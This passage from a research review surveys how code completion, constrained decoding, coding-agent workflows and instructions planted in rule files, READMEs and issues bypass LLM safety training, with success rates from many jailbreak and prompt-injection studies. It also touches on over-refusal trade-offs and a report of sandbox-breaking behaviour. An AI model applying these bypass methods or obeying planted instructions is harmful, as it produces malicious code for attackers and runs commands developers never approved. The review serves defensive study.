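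The most likely explanation is that capable models can often recognise a harmful request in code but don't reliably refuse it when asked to complete the program. Smaller models may not recognise it at all. Developers would need different fixes for the two cases, because having the same model review the request again helps only if it can recognise the harm.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Another explanation concerns where in an answer a refusal happens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model produces, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared safety-trained models with the untrained models they came from. At each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how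 much two sets of predictions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones.

The opening words of an answer could even substitute for safety training. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answer with a short apology and the start of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For safety-trained models, the rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer.

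Qi and colleagues blame the training examples and rewards. People rarely write example answers that begin by helping and then refuse. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it also rarely produces harmful openings, so it has few chances to be rewarded for recovering from them.

Safety training has most of its effect at the start of a response, where a refusal would normally appear. A model that begins by importing a library or defining a class has already passed that point. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested a similar case. They asked ten models for malicious programs and restricted the output to valid code, which ruled out a refusal in prose. The attack success rate rose by more than 30 percentage points on average. The requests were undisguised, so a failure to recognise a disguise can't explain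 the increase.

Safety training can reach beyond the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version done in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers. The staged models also held up better when an attacker supplied the beginning of the answer. The approach is promising for code, although a model that resists a supplied opening may not resist a disguised request.

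### Code with and without its instructions

One of CodeMimicry's results is hard to explain by the format alone. Each attack combines an unfinished program with a fixed wrapper, which contains instructions for completing the code and presenting the result, along with text that discourages refusal. Liang and colleagues tested different versions of the wrapper on GPT-4o.

| Version | Attack success rate |
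|---|---|
| Full wrapper | 90% |
| Full wrapper, reworded | 72% |
| Brief request to complete the code | 40% |
| Code alone | 36% |
| Wrapper without the wording that discourages refusal | 32% |

The unfinished program alone succeeded about a third of the time, so the code matters. But removing the wording that discourages refusal reduced success by 58 percentage points, leaving the attack no more effective than the code alone. With 50 requests, the last three rows differ by only two requests each, too few to rank them. Competing objectives would predict the large drop, which resembles what Wei and colleagues found with plain English requests.

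The experiment can't show how much of the attack's success comes from the wrapper and how much from the code, because it never pairs the wrapper with a request in prose. The effect of each may depend on the other. Similar instructions tested by Wei and colleagues worked on only a quarter of plain requests, although they used an older model and different requests.

*EquaCode* (2025) supports a larger role for code. It compares prompts that ask for the steps of a harmful task in prose with prompts that turn the task into code completion. Switching to code improved the attack by 64% on GPT-4 and 72% on GPT-4 Turbo, apparently in percentage points. The code prompts may also have added other instructions, so this comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of format either. Li and colleagues found that plain requests in JSON or XML rarely worked on most models, which suggests that not every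 unfamiliar structure is enough to bypass safety training.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests one way to reconcile these results. It proposes that a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. On that view, safety training could have covered the wrapper and the code separately but not together. Mismatched generalization would then explain even the effect of the wrapper, so the two ideas are hard to test separately on real attacks.

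### Whether reasoning first closes the gap

So far, reasoning before answering hasn't been enough to protect models from disguised requests, even if they can recognise such requests when asked to look for them. Liang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, and CodeMimicry succeeded 92% of the time. SafeChain, a version with additional safety training on its reasoning, did no better, at 94%. Safepath, a version that intervenes early in the reasoning, reduced the rate to 42%. Two automated attacks in prose succeeded against Safepath only 4% and 8% of the time, so the better training again protected against attacks in prose much more than attacks in code.

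Training a model to reason can weaken its safety training, even when the exercises are harmless problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on a group of base models and 60% to 95% of the time on versions trained to reason with such exercises.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that models can still recognise harmful requests after this training, even when they no longer refuse them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In several poorly protected reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components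 that carry information between tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Better protected models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. These tests used prose rather than code, but they show that a model can recognise harm during its reasoning and still fail to refuse.

Telling a model to check for harmful content may improve safety more than telling it to reason in general. In *Think Before You Code*, Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) asked six models to write ordinary functions in which one parameter had an offensive name. General step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to safety. Requiring an explicit check for harmful language before any code raised an overall score for working code, safe naming and warnings by a factor of 1.3 to 3.4. The offensive names were in plain view, which made them easier to catch than CodeMimicry's requests, which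 are spread across a program. Even so, the check couldn't compensate when a model didn't recognise the words as offensive.

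## Tools whose output leaves no room for a refusal

A chat assistant can refuse a harmful request in a sentence, but some tools are designed to output only code or data in a fixed format, where a sentence would be an error. In inline completion, even if the model recognises that a request is harmful, a refusal would appear in the middle of the developer's program, and the task does not call for one. Constrained decoding can make an ordinary refusal impossible, because it uses a grammar or schema to rule out every token that would break the required format.

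### Attacks on Copilot and Amazon Q

Most of what is known about jailbreaking inline completion comes from a 2024 study in which Cheng and colleagues attacked two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q. They had GPT-4 write 80 requests that broke OpenAI's usage policy, 20 each for illegal content, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content. A script operated the keyboard and mouse in the editor, so the attacks had to get past the products' own checks. GPT-4 then judged whether each completion broke the policy. The researchers ran every attack five times and averaged the results.

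The simplest attack put the request in one place in the code and added a short, neutral lead-in to the answer. A more elaborate one spread the request over several parts of a realistic-looking file. The researchers also tried both attacks on three general models through OpenAI's API. Two further attacks, which they could run only on Copilot, kept the request out of the code being edited.

| Where the request was | Copilot | Amazon Q | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
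|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one place in the code | 99.4% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 23.8% | 36.5% |
| Spread through the code | 41.3% | 22.3% | 33.8% | 16.3% | 41.3% |
| In the file's name | 72.5% | – | – | – | – |
| In another open file | 52.3% | – | – | – | – |

Copilot was far more vulnerable to the simplest attack than GPT-4, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from Copilot being a code completion tool. At the time, Copilot ran on a fine-tuned version of Codex, an early OpenAI code model (not the later agent of the same name). Weaker safety training could explain much of the gap, and GPT-3.5, a general model, also did badly.

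The attacks through file names and other open files succeeded less often than the simplest attack, but they are harder to catch because a filter that reads only the code around the cursor would miss them. Cheng and colleagues concluded that security checks need to cover everything the tool puts in the prompt.

The lead-in mattered most in the simplest attack. Without it, the success rate fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on Copilot and from 46.3% to 5.0% on Amazon Q. In the failed attempts, the tools mostly kept writing code rather than refusing, as if the request were another name in the program. The lead-in made a prose answer the natural continuation, much as the beginning of a harmful answer did when Qi and colleagues supplied it.

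Rewriting the simplest attack in Go instead of Python raised its success rate on Amazon Q to 71.3%. On Copilot, the rate stayed almost the same, at 98.8%.

### Checks that have to be fast

Cheng and colleagues argue that live typing leaves time for only light security checks, and that the two products therefore relied mainly on lists of sensitive words. They didn't measure how long the checks took or test whether slower ones would have caught more attacks, so the time limit is a plausible but untested explanation.

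The filtering the researchers observed seems to follow simple rules. Copilot blocked text that contained both "@" and a full stop, presumably to catch email addresses, and the researchers found the rule easy to avoid. Amazon Q often cut suggestions short when the request was for pornography, and attacks in that category succeeded less often.

One proposed defense runs a quick keyword check on the incoming code, then checks the output, more thoroughly if the code looks risky. Most developers would wait no longer than they do now. But structure-based attacks are designed to get past keyword checks, so their output might never get the thorough check.

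### Personal data from the training set

Cheng and colleagues tested whether Copilot would reproduce personal details from the public repositories GitHub used to train it. They had it complete GitHub usernames, then an email address and a location for each user, and compared the results with the users' profiles.

Copilot produced 2,704 usernames, of which 2,173 belonged to real accounts. Of those accounts, 712 listed an email address, and Copilot gave the exact address for 54 (7.6%). Of the 1,109 that listed a location, Copilot matched 314 (28%), but only 100 of those matches were exact. In the other 214, one location contained the other, as "Lisbon, Portugal" contains "Portugal".

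The abstract calls the 314 matches physical addresses, which makes the result sound worse than it was. The location on a GitHub profile is whatever the user chose to enter, and it is often just a city or country.

Some of the matches may also be correct guesses. A username can reveal a person's name or language, and many people use the same name for their email. Separating guessing from memory would have required a comparison group of accounts missing from the training data. The test could also confirm only details that were public on GitHub at the time, so it can't show how often Copilot would reveal private ones.

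### What GitHub checks now

GitHub now describes a longer series of checks. According to Salva, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, a server tests each prompt for toxic language, relevance to software development and attempts to trick the model into revealing how it works. It then tests each response for toxic language, relevance, obvious bugs and common security flaws, and cuts off responses that contain email addresses, GitHub web addresses, IP addresses or passwords written into code. That filter would catch the usernames and email addresses in the extraction test if it recognises them in whatever form the model writes them.

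GitHub also tests inline suggestions for vulnerability to jailbreaks. When it updates the underlying model or significantly changes the training data, it runs adversarial tests, compares the results with those of the version already in use, and has people review anything that got worse. The rule that the model must give a fixed refusal can work alongside the rule that it may produce only code edits, because software can easily recognise a fixed refusal and show the developer nothing.

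These descriptions are undated and omit attack success rates, so it's unclear which measures are newer than the attacks or how well they work. Nobody appears to have published a retest of inline completion in 2025 or 2026. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) tested only Copilot's chat and agent modes. The 99.4% therefore applies to a 2024 product whose model GitHub has since replaced. There is still some reason for concern, because the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested in 2025 almost never refused to fill a gap in a malicious program.

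### How constrained decoding removes a refusal

Programs that read a model's output usually need it in an exact format, and a missing bracket or unexpected sentence can make them fail. A developer can prevent this by supplying a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and what each may contain, or a grammar, which gives the rules for a whole language such as Python. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all turn the developer's schema into a grammar that limits which tokens the model can choose at each step.

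Suppose the model has received a prompt $p$ and has already written the tokens $y_{<t}$. The software works out the set $V_G(y_{<t})$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid output under the grammar $G$. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1:

$$P_G(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \in V_G(y_{<t})]}{\sum_{v \in V_G(y_{<t})} P(v \mid p, y_{<t})}$$

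For example, suppose someone asks a model what colour the car outside their house is, and the format allows only "red", "blue" or "green". The model can't see the car. Without the restriction, it would start to explain this with probability 90%, answer "red" with probability 4%, "blue" with 3% and "green" with 1%, and give some other reply with 2%. Masking removes the explanation and the other replies, then scales the colours' combined 8% up to 100%, so "red" rises to 50%, "blue" to 37.5% and "green" to 12.5%.

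The model's initial probability of declining doesn't affect the result. If the explanation had started at 99.9% and the colours had shared the remaining 0.1% in the same proportions, the final probabilities would be the same. Safety training that only makes a refusal more likely therefore has no effect once the grammar has removed that refusal. To help, the training must also change the relative probabilities of the outputs the grammar still allows.

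A code grammar is less restrictive than this example, because a Python program can contain English in its comments and strings. A model could refuse in a comment or by writing a function that does nothing, but it would need to have learned to do so, and most safety training teaches refusals in ordinary prose.

### Ordinary grammars and malicious requests

An attacker can use an off-the-shelf grammar instead of designing one. Yitong Zhang and colleagues used one for Python in the ten-model test described earlier. They took 182 requests from RMCBench and 320 from a similar set, MalwareBench. They ran five of the models on their own machines and reached the other five through commercial APIs. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful and, more strictly, whether its code did what the request asked.

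| Models | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, Python grammar | Matched request, no grammar | Matched request, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five through APIs | 22.0% | 67.4% | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The grammar made more difference on the API models, which refused more often without it. The CodeJailbreaker attack, which hides a request's purpose in a commit message, produced harmful answers from these models only 40% of the time. The effect doesn't seem to be specific to Python. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, grammars for Python, C++ and Java all gave success rates above 70%, compared with well under 40% without a grammar.

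On the stricter measure, only about a third of the API models' answers matched the request. As in the CodeJailbreaker study, the judge only read the code. In a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with human reviewers 87% of the time on harmfulness and 85% of the time on whether the code matched the request.

The effect varied. For Llama 3 8B, the grammar raised the rate of harmful answers on RMCBench only from 60% to 63%. On MalwareBench, it led the model to give more harmful answers but fewer that matched the request.

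GPT-5 sometimes refused within the grammar, often by writing `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Its rate of harmful answers on RMCBench rose from 32% to 55%, while MiniMax-M2.7's rose from 20% to 86%. But with a stricter grammar that excluded `pass`, GPT-5's rate reached 70%. If a model has only one way to refuse in code, a grammar can block it as easily as it blocks a refusal in prose.

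The researchers also tried more safety training of the usual kind, training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to prefer prose refusals over harmful code. Its average rate of harmful answers fell from 28% to 5% without a grammar, but only from 83% to 77% with the Python grammar. Two other models improved more under the grammar, but both still gave harmful answers about 46% of the time. Training models to answer safely in code worked much better.

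### Requests carried by the schema

The schema can also carry the harmful request itself. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this on 13 models. In the first, the prompt is harmless, and the schema contains the request as fixed text that the model must copy into its answer. In the second, the attacker splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful alone.

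The first design succeeded 95.8% of the time on average across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Llama 3.1 8B, JBShield, a defence that checks the prompt, cut the success rates of five prompt-only attacks to below 1% but made no difference to the versions with the request in the schema. Checking the schema helped because the harmful words appeared there in full. When Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, checked the schema, the average success rate on the three commercial models fell from 95.8% to 7.9%.

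The second design was much harder to catch. Its average success rates ranged from 94.3% to 99.5% on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and Llama Guard lowered them by only about two percentage points. GPT-4o, used as a guard that read the prompt and schema together, flagged 24% of the attacks, which left a success rate of 75.8% when GPT-4o was also the target. It flagged only 5% when the two parts arrived in separate messages, because it checked one message at a time.

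The second design may work mainly because the model has to reassemble the request, as in CodeChameleon, rather than because of masking. That kind of disguise can succeed without any grammar. The results on smaller models fit this explanation. On Llama 3 8B, the split request succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 84% for the request written out in the schema. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the small model's trouble reassembling the request.

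The researchers also looked at how the first few tokens of Phi-3.5-MoE's answer changed with the form of the request. The model refused a direct request with a probability near 100%, and requiring JSON roughly halved that. Writing the request into the schema eliminated direct refusals, but harmless continuations were still likely until the researchers added a system prompt. Masking therefore prevents a direct refusal but does not guarantee a harmful answer.

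A grammar can interfere with other defences too. Circuit Breakers is a training method that disrupts a model's internal activations when they begin to look harmful, which may make the model break off. Under a grammar, the model can't end its answer early, because the stop token is also masked until the format is complete. On Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers still reduced the first design's success rate from 84% to 32%. When the researchers combined that schema with a prompt from AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak, the protected model gave harmful answers 78% of the time, compared with 6% for the prompt alone.

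### Who can set the format

Only people who can choose the schema or grammar can carry out these attacks, and who can choose it depends on the deployment. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can apply any grammar, since common programs for running models, such as vLLM and SGLang, include the feature. But they could also retrain the model to stop refusing, or write the start of its answer for it, so the grammar gives them an easy way to do something they could already do.

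Customers of a commercial API can't change the model, but they can send a schema with each request, and some providers also accept grammars. Constrained decoding therefore lets them do more than they could with an ordinary prompt. The attacker in both studies is either such a customer or someone running a local model, so the attacks are jailbreaks rather than indirect prompt injections.

A developer using a finished coding assistant usually has less control. They can write the prompt and arrange the project, but the company that makes the assistant decides the output format, as GitHub does for inline suggestions. A malicious user can't restrict the output to a Python grammar unless the product offers that setting.

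Coding agents may connect to tools from other companies, and each tool can come with a schema for its inputs. If an agent forces the model's output to follow a third party's schema, that third party controls part of the output format. Neither study tested this kind of attack, but companies that build agents would be wise to treat third-party schemas as untrusted input and check the text inside them.

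### Refusals outside the format

Model providers have tried to solve this problem by returning refusals separately from normal output. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a refusal may not fit the developer's schema, so the API puts it in its own field. OpenAI included this field when it launched the feature, according to *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

Neither study tested constrained decoding for Claude, which Anthropic added later, with a public beta in November 2025 and a general release in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the output may not match the required format. The grammar also doesn't apply to the model's thinking before it answers, so the model can still consider the request in prose. Customers can't combine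 JSON outputs with a prefilled answer, which removes one way to supply the opening words. Separate classifiers can also stop a response while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. Such a refusal doesn't depend on the model producing any particular token.

A separate channel for refusals helps only if it is used. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-4o that already supported OpenAI's feature, which had included a way to refuse from the start. With no guard on the schema, their first attack design still succeeded on every AdvBench request.

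The researchers reported the attacks in early 2025 to OpenAI, Google and the maintainers of XGrammar, a widely used program for constrained decoding, who acknowledged the problem. Outsiders can't see whether the two companies have fixed their systems. Among other fixes, the researchers propose a refusal token that no grammar can mask. In the car example, keeping the refusal among the allowed tokens would give it a probability of 0.90/0.98, or about 92%. That would protect against the plain requests in Yitong Zhang's study, at least for models that would have refused them in prose. It would protect much less against a split request, because a model that doesn't detect the harm gives the refusal token little probability.

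## Coding agents that write what they refuse in chat

A coding agent talks to the developer in ordinary prose, so its format allows it to refuse a request. But it writes most of its output to files, and a safety check that covers only the conversation may miss it.

Suppose a model had to refuse questions about descaling kettles. In chat, a safety check would need to cover only one question and one answer. An agent working on a household-advice app might find the question in a data file, write the answer into another file, and tell the developer only that it had updated the project. Kettles would never come up in the conversation, and every step would look like ordinary programming. Tan and colleagues point out that harmful text can also sit in the names, comments and strings of a program that otherwise works normally. To judge whether an agent behaved safely, someone has to review the whole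 session and the files it produced.

### The same requests in chat and in a project

In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (July 2026), Abhishek Kumar and Carsten Maple compared the two situations in GitHub Copilot using 204 harmful requests. Of these, 78 came from Hammurabi's Code, a set about software, and the rest came from the broader sets HarmBench and AdvBench. They sent each request to two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), which gave 816 responses per condition.

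In the three simple conditions, the researchers typed the request into the chat, had the model read it from a data file, or asked for a single code edit that would contain the answer. In the fourth, they had the agent spend several turns building and improving software for testing another model's safety, and the harmful answers appeared as data in the files it wrote.

The models gave 8 harmful responses out of 816 in each simple condition and 816 out of 816 in the full workflow. The researchers supplied the harmful requests but none of the answers. All the harmful responses in the simple conditions came from Hammurabi's Code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced half of them.

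Two experts independently read all 816 workflow responses without knowing which model had written them. They counted a response only if it was specific and usable and did what the request asked, and they agreed every time. However, the researchers had already found all the responses harmful in a first check, so the experts had no refusals or harmless answers to pick out. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how they would have handled borderline cases.

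The 816 responses weren't independent trials, because the agent wrote them in batches within continuing sessions. Once it had written the first batch, it may have been more likely to write the next. With independent trials, the true success rate would almost certainly be above 99%, but this dependence makes that estimate less certain. Even so, the difference between 1% and 100% is far too large to be explained by judging errors or chance.

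### Three possible causes

Kumar and Maple conclude that the multi-turn workflow caused the failure. Their comparison rules out some simpler explanations, since neither putting the request in a file nor asking for the answer in code was enough to cause it. But the full workflow differed from the simple conditions in at least three ways at once: the agent was working on a real project with files and programs, the conversation had many turns, and the stated purpose was safety evaluation.

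To separate these explanations, researchers would have to hold the same long conversation in a chat without tools, give the agent an equally long project with some other purpose, and present the safety evaluation in a single message. The study did none of these. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. If it was the length of the conversation, ordinary chat assistants may be just as exposed. If it was the stated purpose, the result of 816 out of 816 may greatly overstate the risk from agents in other kinds of project.

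The purpose is a plausible cause because it resembles legitimate work. Safety teams build such software, and they need examples of harmful answers to check whether a filter catches them. A model that refused to help would sometimes obstruct their work.

The sessions ran from April to June 2026. The providers may have changed their systems since then, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models.

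### Whether fuller workspaces weaken refusals

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, varied the workspace more systematically with a test called JAWS-Bench. They tested OpenHands, an open-source agent that can use different models. In the first workspace, an empty folder, the agent received one of 182 written requests for a malicious program. In the second, it had to complete one of 100 unfinished malicious files. In the third, it had to supply a missing function in one of 180 malicious multi-file projects.

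Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. If the result was harmful, a second system checked that the code was valid and ran it in an isolated environment. The table averages the six models with results for all three workspaces. Each column counts only attempts that also passed the previous test.

| Workspace | Agent complied | Result was harmful | Code was valid | Code ran without errors |
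|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 56% | 54% | 50% | 28% |
| One file | 78% | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Several files | 84% | 74% | 60% | 31% |

The paper gives a slightly higher compliance rate for the empty folder, 61%, apparently because that average includes a seventh model. Code that ran without errors didn't necessarily do any damage. The low figure for single files is partly due to editing errors. In about half of those runs, the agent failed at least once to find the text it was supposed to replace.

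The averages rose from one workspace to the next, but individual models often didn't follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 complied 33% of the time in an empty folder, 98% with one file and 97% with several. Mistral Large fell from 77% to 57%, then rose to 75%. Llama 3.1 70B produced harmful results less often at each step, at 70%, 53% and 45%. Saha and colleagues attribute these exceptions to trouble with the edits rather than better safety.

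The fuller workspaces also contained malicious code from the start, and the agent had to add only a missing piece. This kind of task can weaken refusals even when a model isn't running as an agent. *RMCBench* (2024), the source of the first two sets of tasks, tested 11 models on their own. On average, they refused 40% of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only 12% of requests to complete or translate code that was already malicious. A better test of the workspace's effect would give the agent the same written request in an empty folder and in a folder of harmless code.

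Saha and colleagues isolated the agent's effect in one comparison by sending the same openly malicious requests to seven models with and without it. The average rate of harmful results was 31% without the agent and 45% with it. The paper reports a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven models' separate ratios. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34% to 15%, mostly because the agent stopped to ask questions that nobody was there to answer.

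Developers could fix one apparent cause. In some logged runs, the model refused at first, the agent program automatically told it to continue, and the model then reversed its decision while planning the work. A chat assistant's refusal usually ends the exchange, but this program treated it as an unfinished step. Agents could instead record a refusal and stop until a person intervenes.

Saha and colleagues also told the agent to inspect the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. On the multi-file projects, compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of five models and barely changed for Qwen3-235B. All the projects were malicious, so the experiment couldn't measure how much legitimate work the instruction would block.

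### Older tests of agents and plain requests

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also compared models with and without an agent, asking nine models to write 160 functions from headings and descriptions of malicious behaviour. The average refusal rate was 43% for the models alone and 30% for the agents. Every model refused less often as an agent, but the difference was under six percentage points for five of them. GPT-3.5's drop from 88% to 31% accounts for half of the average change. The agents could see a judge's score and revise their code, so they had more chances to produce an answer.

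The larger part of RedCode asked agents to carry out risky operations, such as deleting a system file, in 4,050 test cases. Agents refused less often when the request described the operation in plain language than when it contained the code. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* cites this result in reverse. Guo and colleagues suggest that a description looks less dangerous because the agent must interpret it before anything happens. But a command that deletes a password file shows exactly what it will do. Writing a harmful request as code can therefore make the harm more obvious.

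Together, these tests support a weaker conclusion than the Copilot study does. Agents usually refuse less often than the same models do alone, and unfinished malicious code often lowers refusals further. But the size of the effect varies greatly between models, and neither JAWS-Bench nor RedCode found a general jump from almost no harmful answers to only harmful ones.

Refusals also vary considerably by subject, even without a workspace. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) introduced the Hammurabi's Code set in *Code Red!* and put its 509 requests directly to 70 models. The requests cover 26 subjects in three groups: copyright, malware, and other unfair or dangerous uses. A classifier labeled each response as a refusal, harmless information, an answer with a warning, or a direct answer.

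Nearly half of the responses about copyright gave harmless information, while refusals and warnings were the most common responses about malware. The models gave direct answers in close to half of cases involving watermarking, attacks on machine-learning models, and software for controlling a computer remotely. Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers, though the correlation with size was weak (−0.27). The three models specialised in code didn't differ noticeably from the others.

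Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that remote-control software has many legitimate uses, such as technical support. The requests stated an illicit purpose, but the models may still have associated such software with ordinary work.

### Requests that defenders also make

Much security work has the same problem. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its website and report the weaknesses, might need working exploit code, and a team writing a malware detector needs malware to test it on. A model that refused everything on these subjects would stop some attackers but also hold back defenders.

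Legitimate safety research can require code that a cautious assistant would have good reason to refuse to write. Guo and colleagues used jailbreak wording to get other models to write some of RedCode's test cases, because the models sometimes refused. Saha and colleagues wrote their malicious projects with a model that had its refusals removed.

Hammurabi's Code can't measure this drawback because it excludes requests with both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports tests of Claude Code on 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the additional safeguards used in its products.

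| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |

The models failed to refuse between 9% and 16% of malicious requests, even though the card doesn't mention disguising the requests. The card doesn't report how many of those attempts produced working malicious code. It also doesn't describe a long workflow like the one in the Copilot study, so a 90% refusal rate on this test isn't evidence that a model would refuse malicious requests in such a workflow.

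The trade-off between refusing malicious requests and completing legitimate ones depends on how many requests are malicious. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 security requests are malicious. At the measured rates, Mythos 5.1 would refuse about 90 of them and fail to complete about 158 of the 9,900 legitimate requests. Opus 5 would refuse about 84 and fail on about 30. Mythos 5.1 would therefore stop roughly seven more malicious requests but fail on about 129 more legitimate ones. The test included only 61 requests of each kind, so the real difference between the two models could easily be smaller or larger. Still, a small change in how often a model completes legitimate requests can affect far more people than a bigger change in how often it refuses malicious ones.

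### Deciding by who is asking

Anthropic addresses this problem by giving different customers different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing defensive security work can apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program.

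The restricted version was first available to a smaller group. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can now also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses, without joining the verification programme.

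Fable's classifiers block requests for penetration testing and exploit generation, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Anthropic acknowledged in September that Fable 5.1's classifiers would still block some harmless requests, though they allowed anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which would mean many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

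Verification lets a penetration tester establish a legitimate purpose without relying on what they type into a prompt. A vetted employee could still misuse the model or lose control of an account. Verification also offers little help with many of the HarmBench and AdvBench requests that are unrelated to security.

For everyone else, the classifiers still have to detect risky work inside a long session. ACS's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* reports that when the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested Fable 5 on authorised, multi-step exploitation work, the model handed every turn to Opus 4.8. This is encouraging because the safeguard held beyond the first message. But O'Reilly's tasks were recognisably about exploitation, whereas the agent in the Copilot study appeared to be improving test software.

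## Instructions planted in the files an assistant reads

Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user wants the harmful output, an indirect prompt injection comes from an outsider who can't type into the developer's chat. It works only if the assistant, while working for the developer, reads the planted text and acts on it.

### How planted text reaches the prompt

Suppose an outsider wants the assistant working on the date parser to put the word "heron" in every commit message. Maloyan and Namiot list many places where the outsider could plant that instruction, four of which are part of everyday programming.

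| Place | Who can put text there | When the assistant receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in `dates.py` | Anyone whose change the project accepts | When the file is open in the editor, or when an agent reads it |
| README, the project's introduction | Anyone whose change the project accepts | When an agent looks up how to install or test the project |
| Rule file | Anyone whose change the project accepts, or who publishes a rule file that the developer downloads | At the start of a session, whatever the task |
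| Issue, such as a bug report on GitHub | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When a developer asks for a fix, or as soon as it appears if the project has an agent that sorts new issues |

Issues are the easiest of the four for a stranger to plant instructions in, and the instructions needn't be visible. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but most agents receive the raw text with the comments included. A maintainer could therefore see an ordinary bug report and miss the instructions that the project's agent reads.

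The harm depends on what the assistant is used for. An inline completion tool can make an unsafe suggestion, and a coding agent can run an unwanted command. An agent that reviews changes or sorts issues can give a wrong verdict, which matters if a person or another program relies on it.

### Commands planted in rule files

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured unwanted commands with a test framework called AIShellJack. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a matching open-source project. They inserted 314 malicious instructions into the rule files, one at a time, covering 70 known attack techniques. Most of the instructions described an action in neutral language and left the assistant to work out the command. The framework prompted Cursor 1.2.2 or GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102 to refactor the project and recorded the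 commands that ran. Both editors could run commands without approval.

Cursor's Auto mode, which picks a model for the user, ran a matching command in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on the TypeScript project.

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
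| Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

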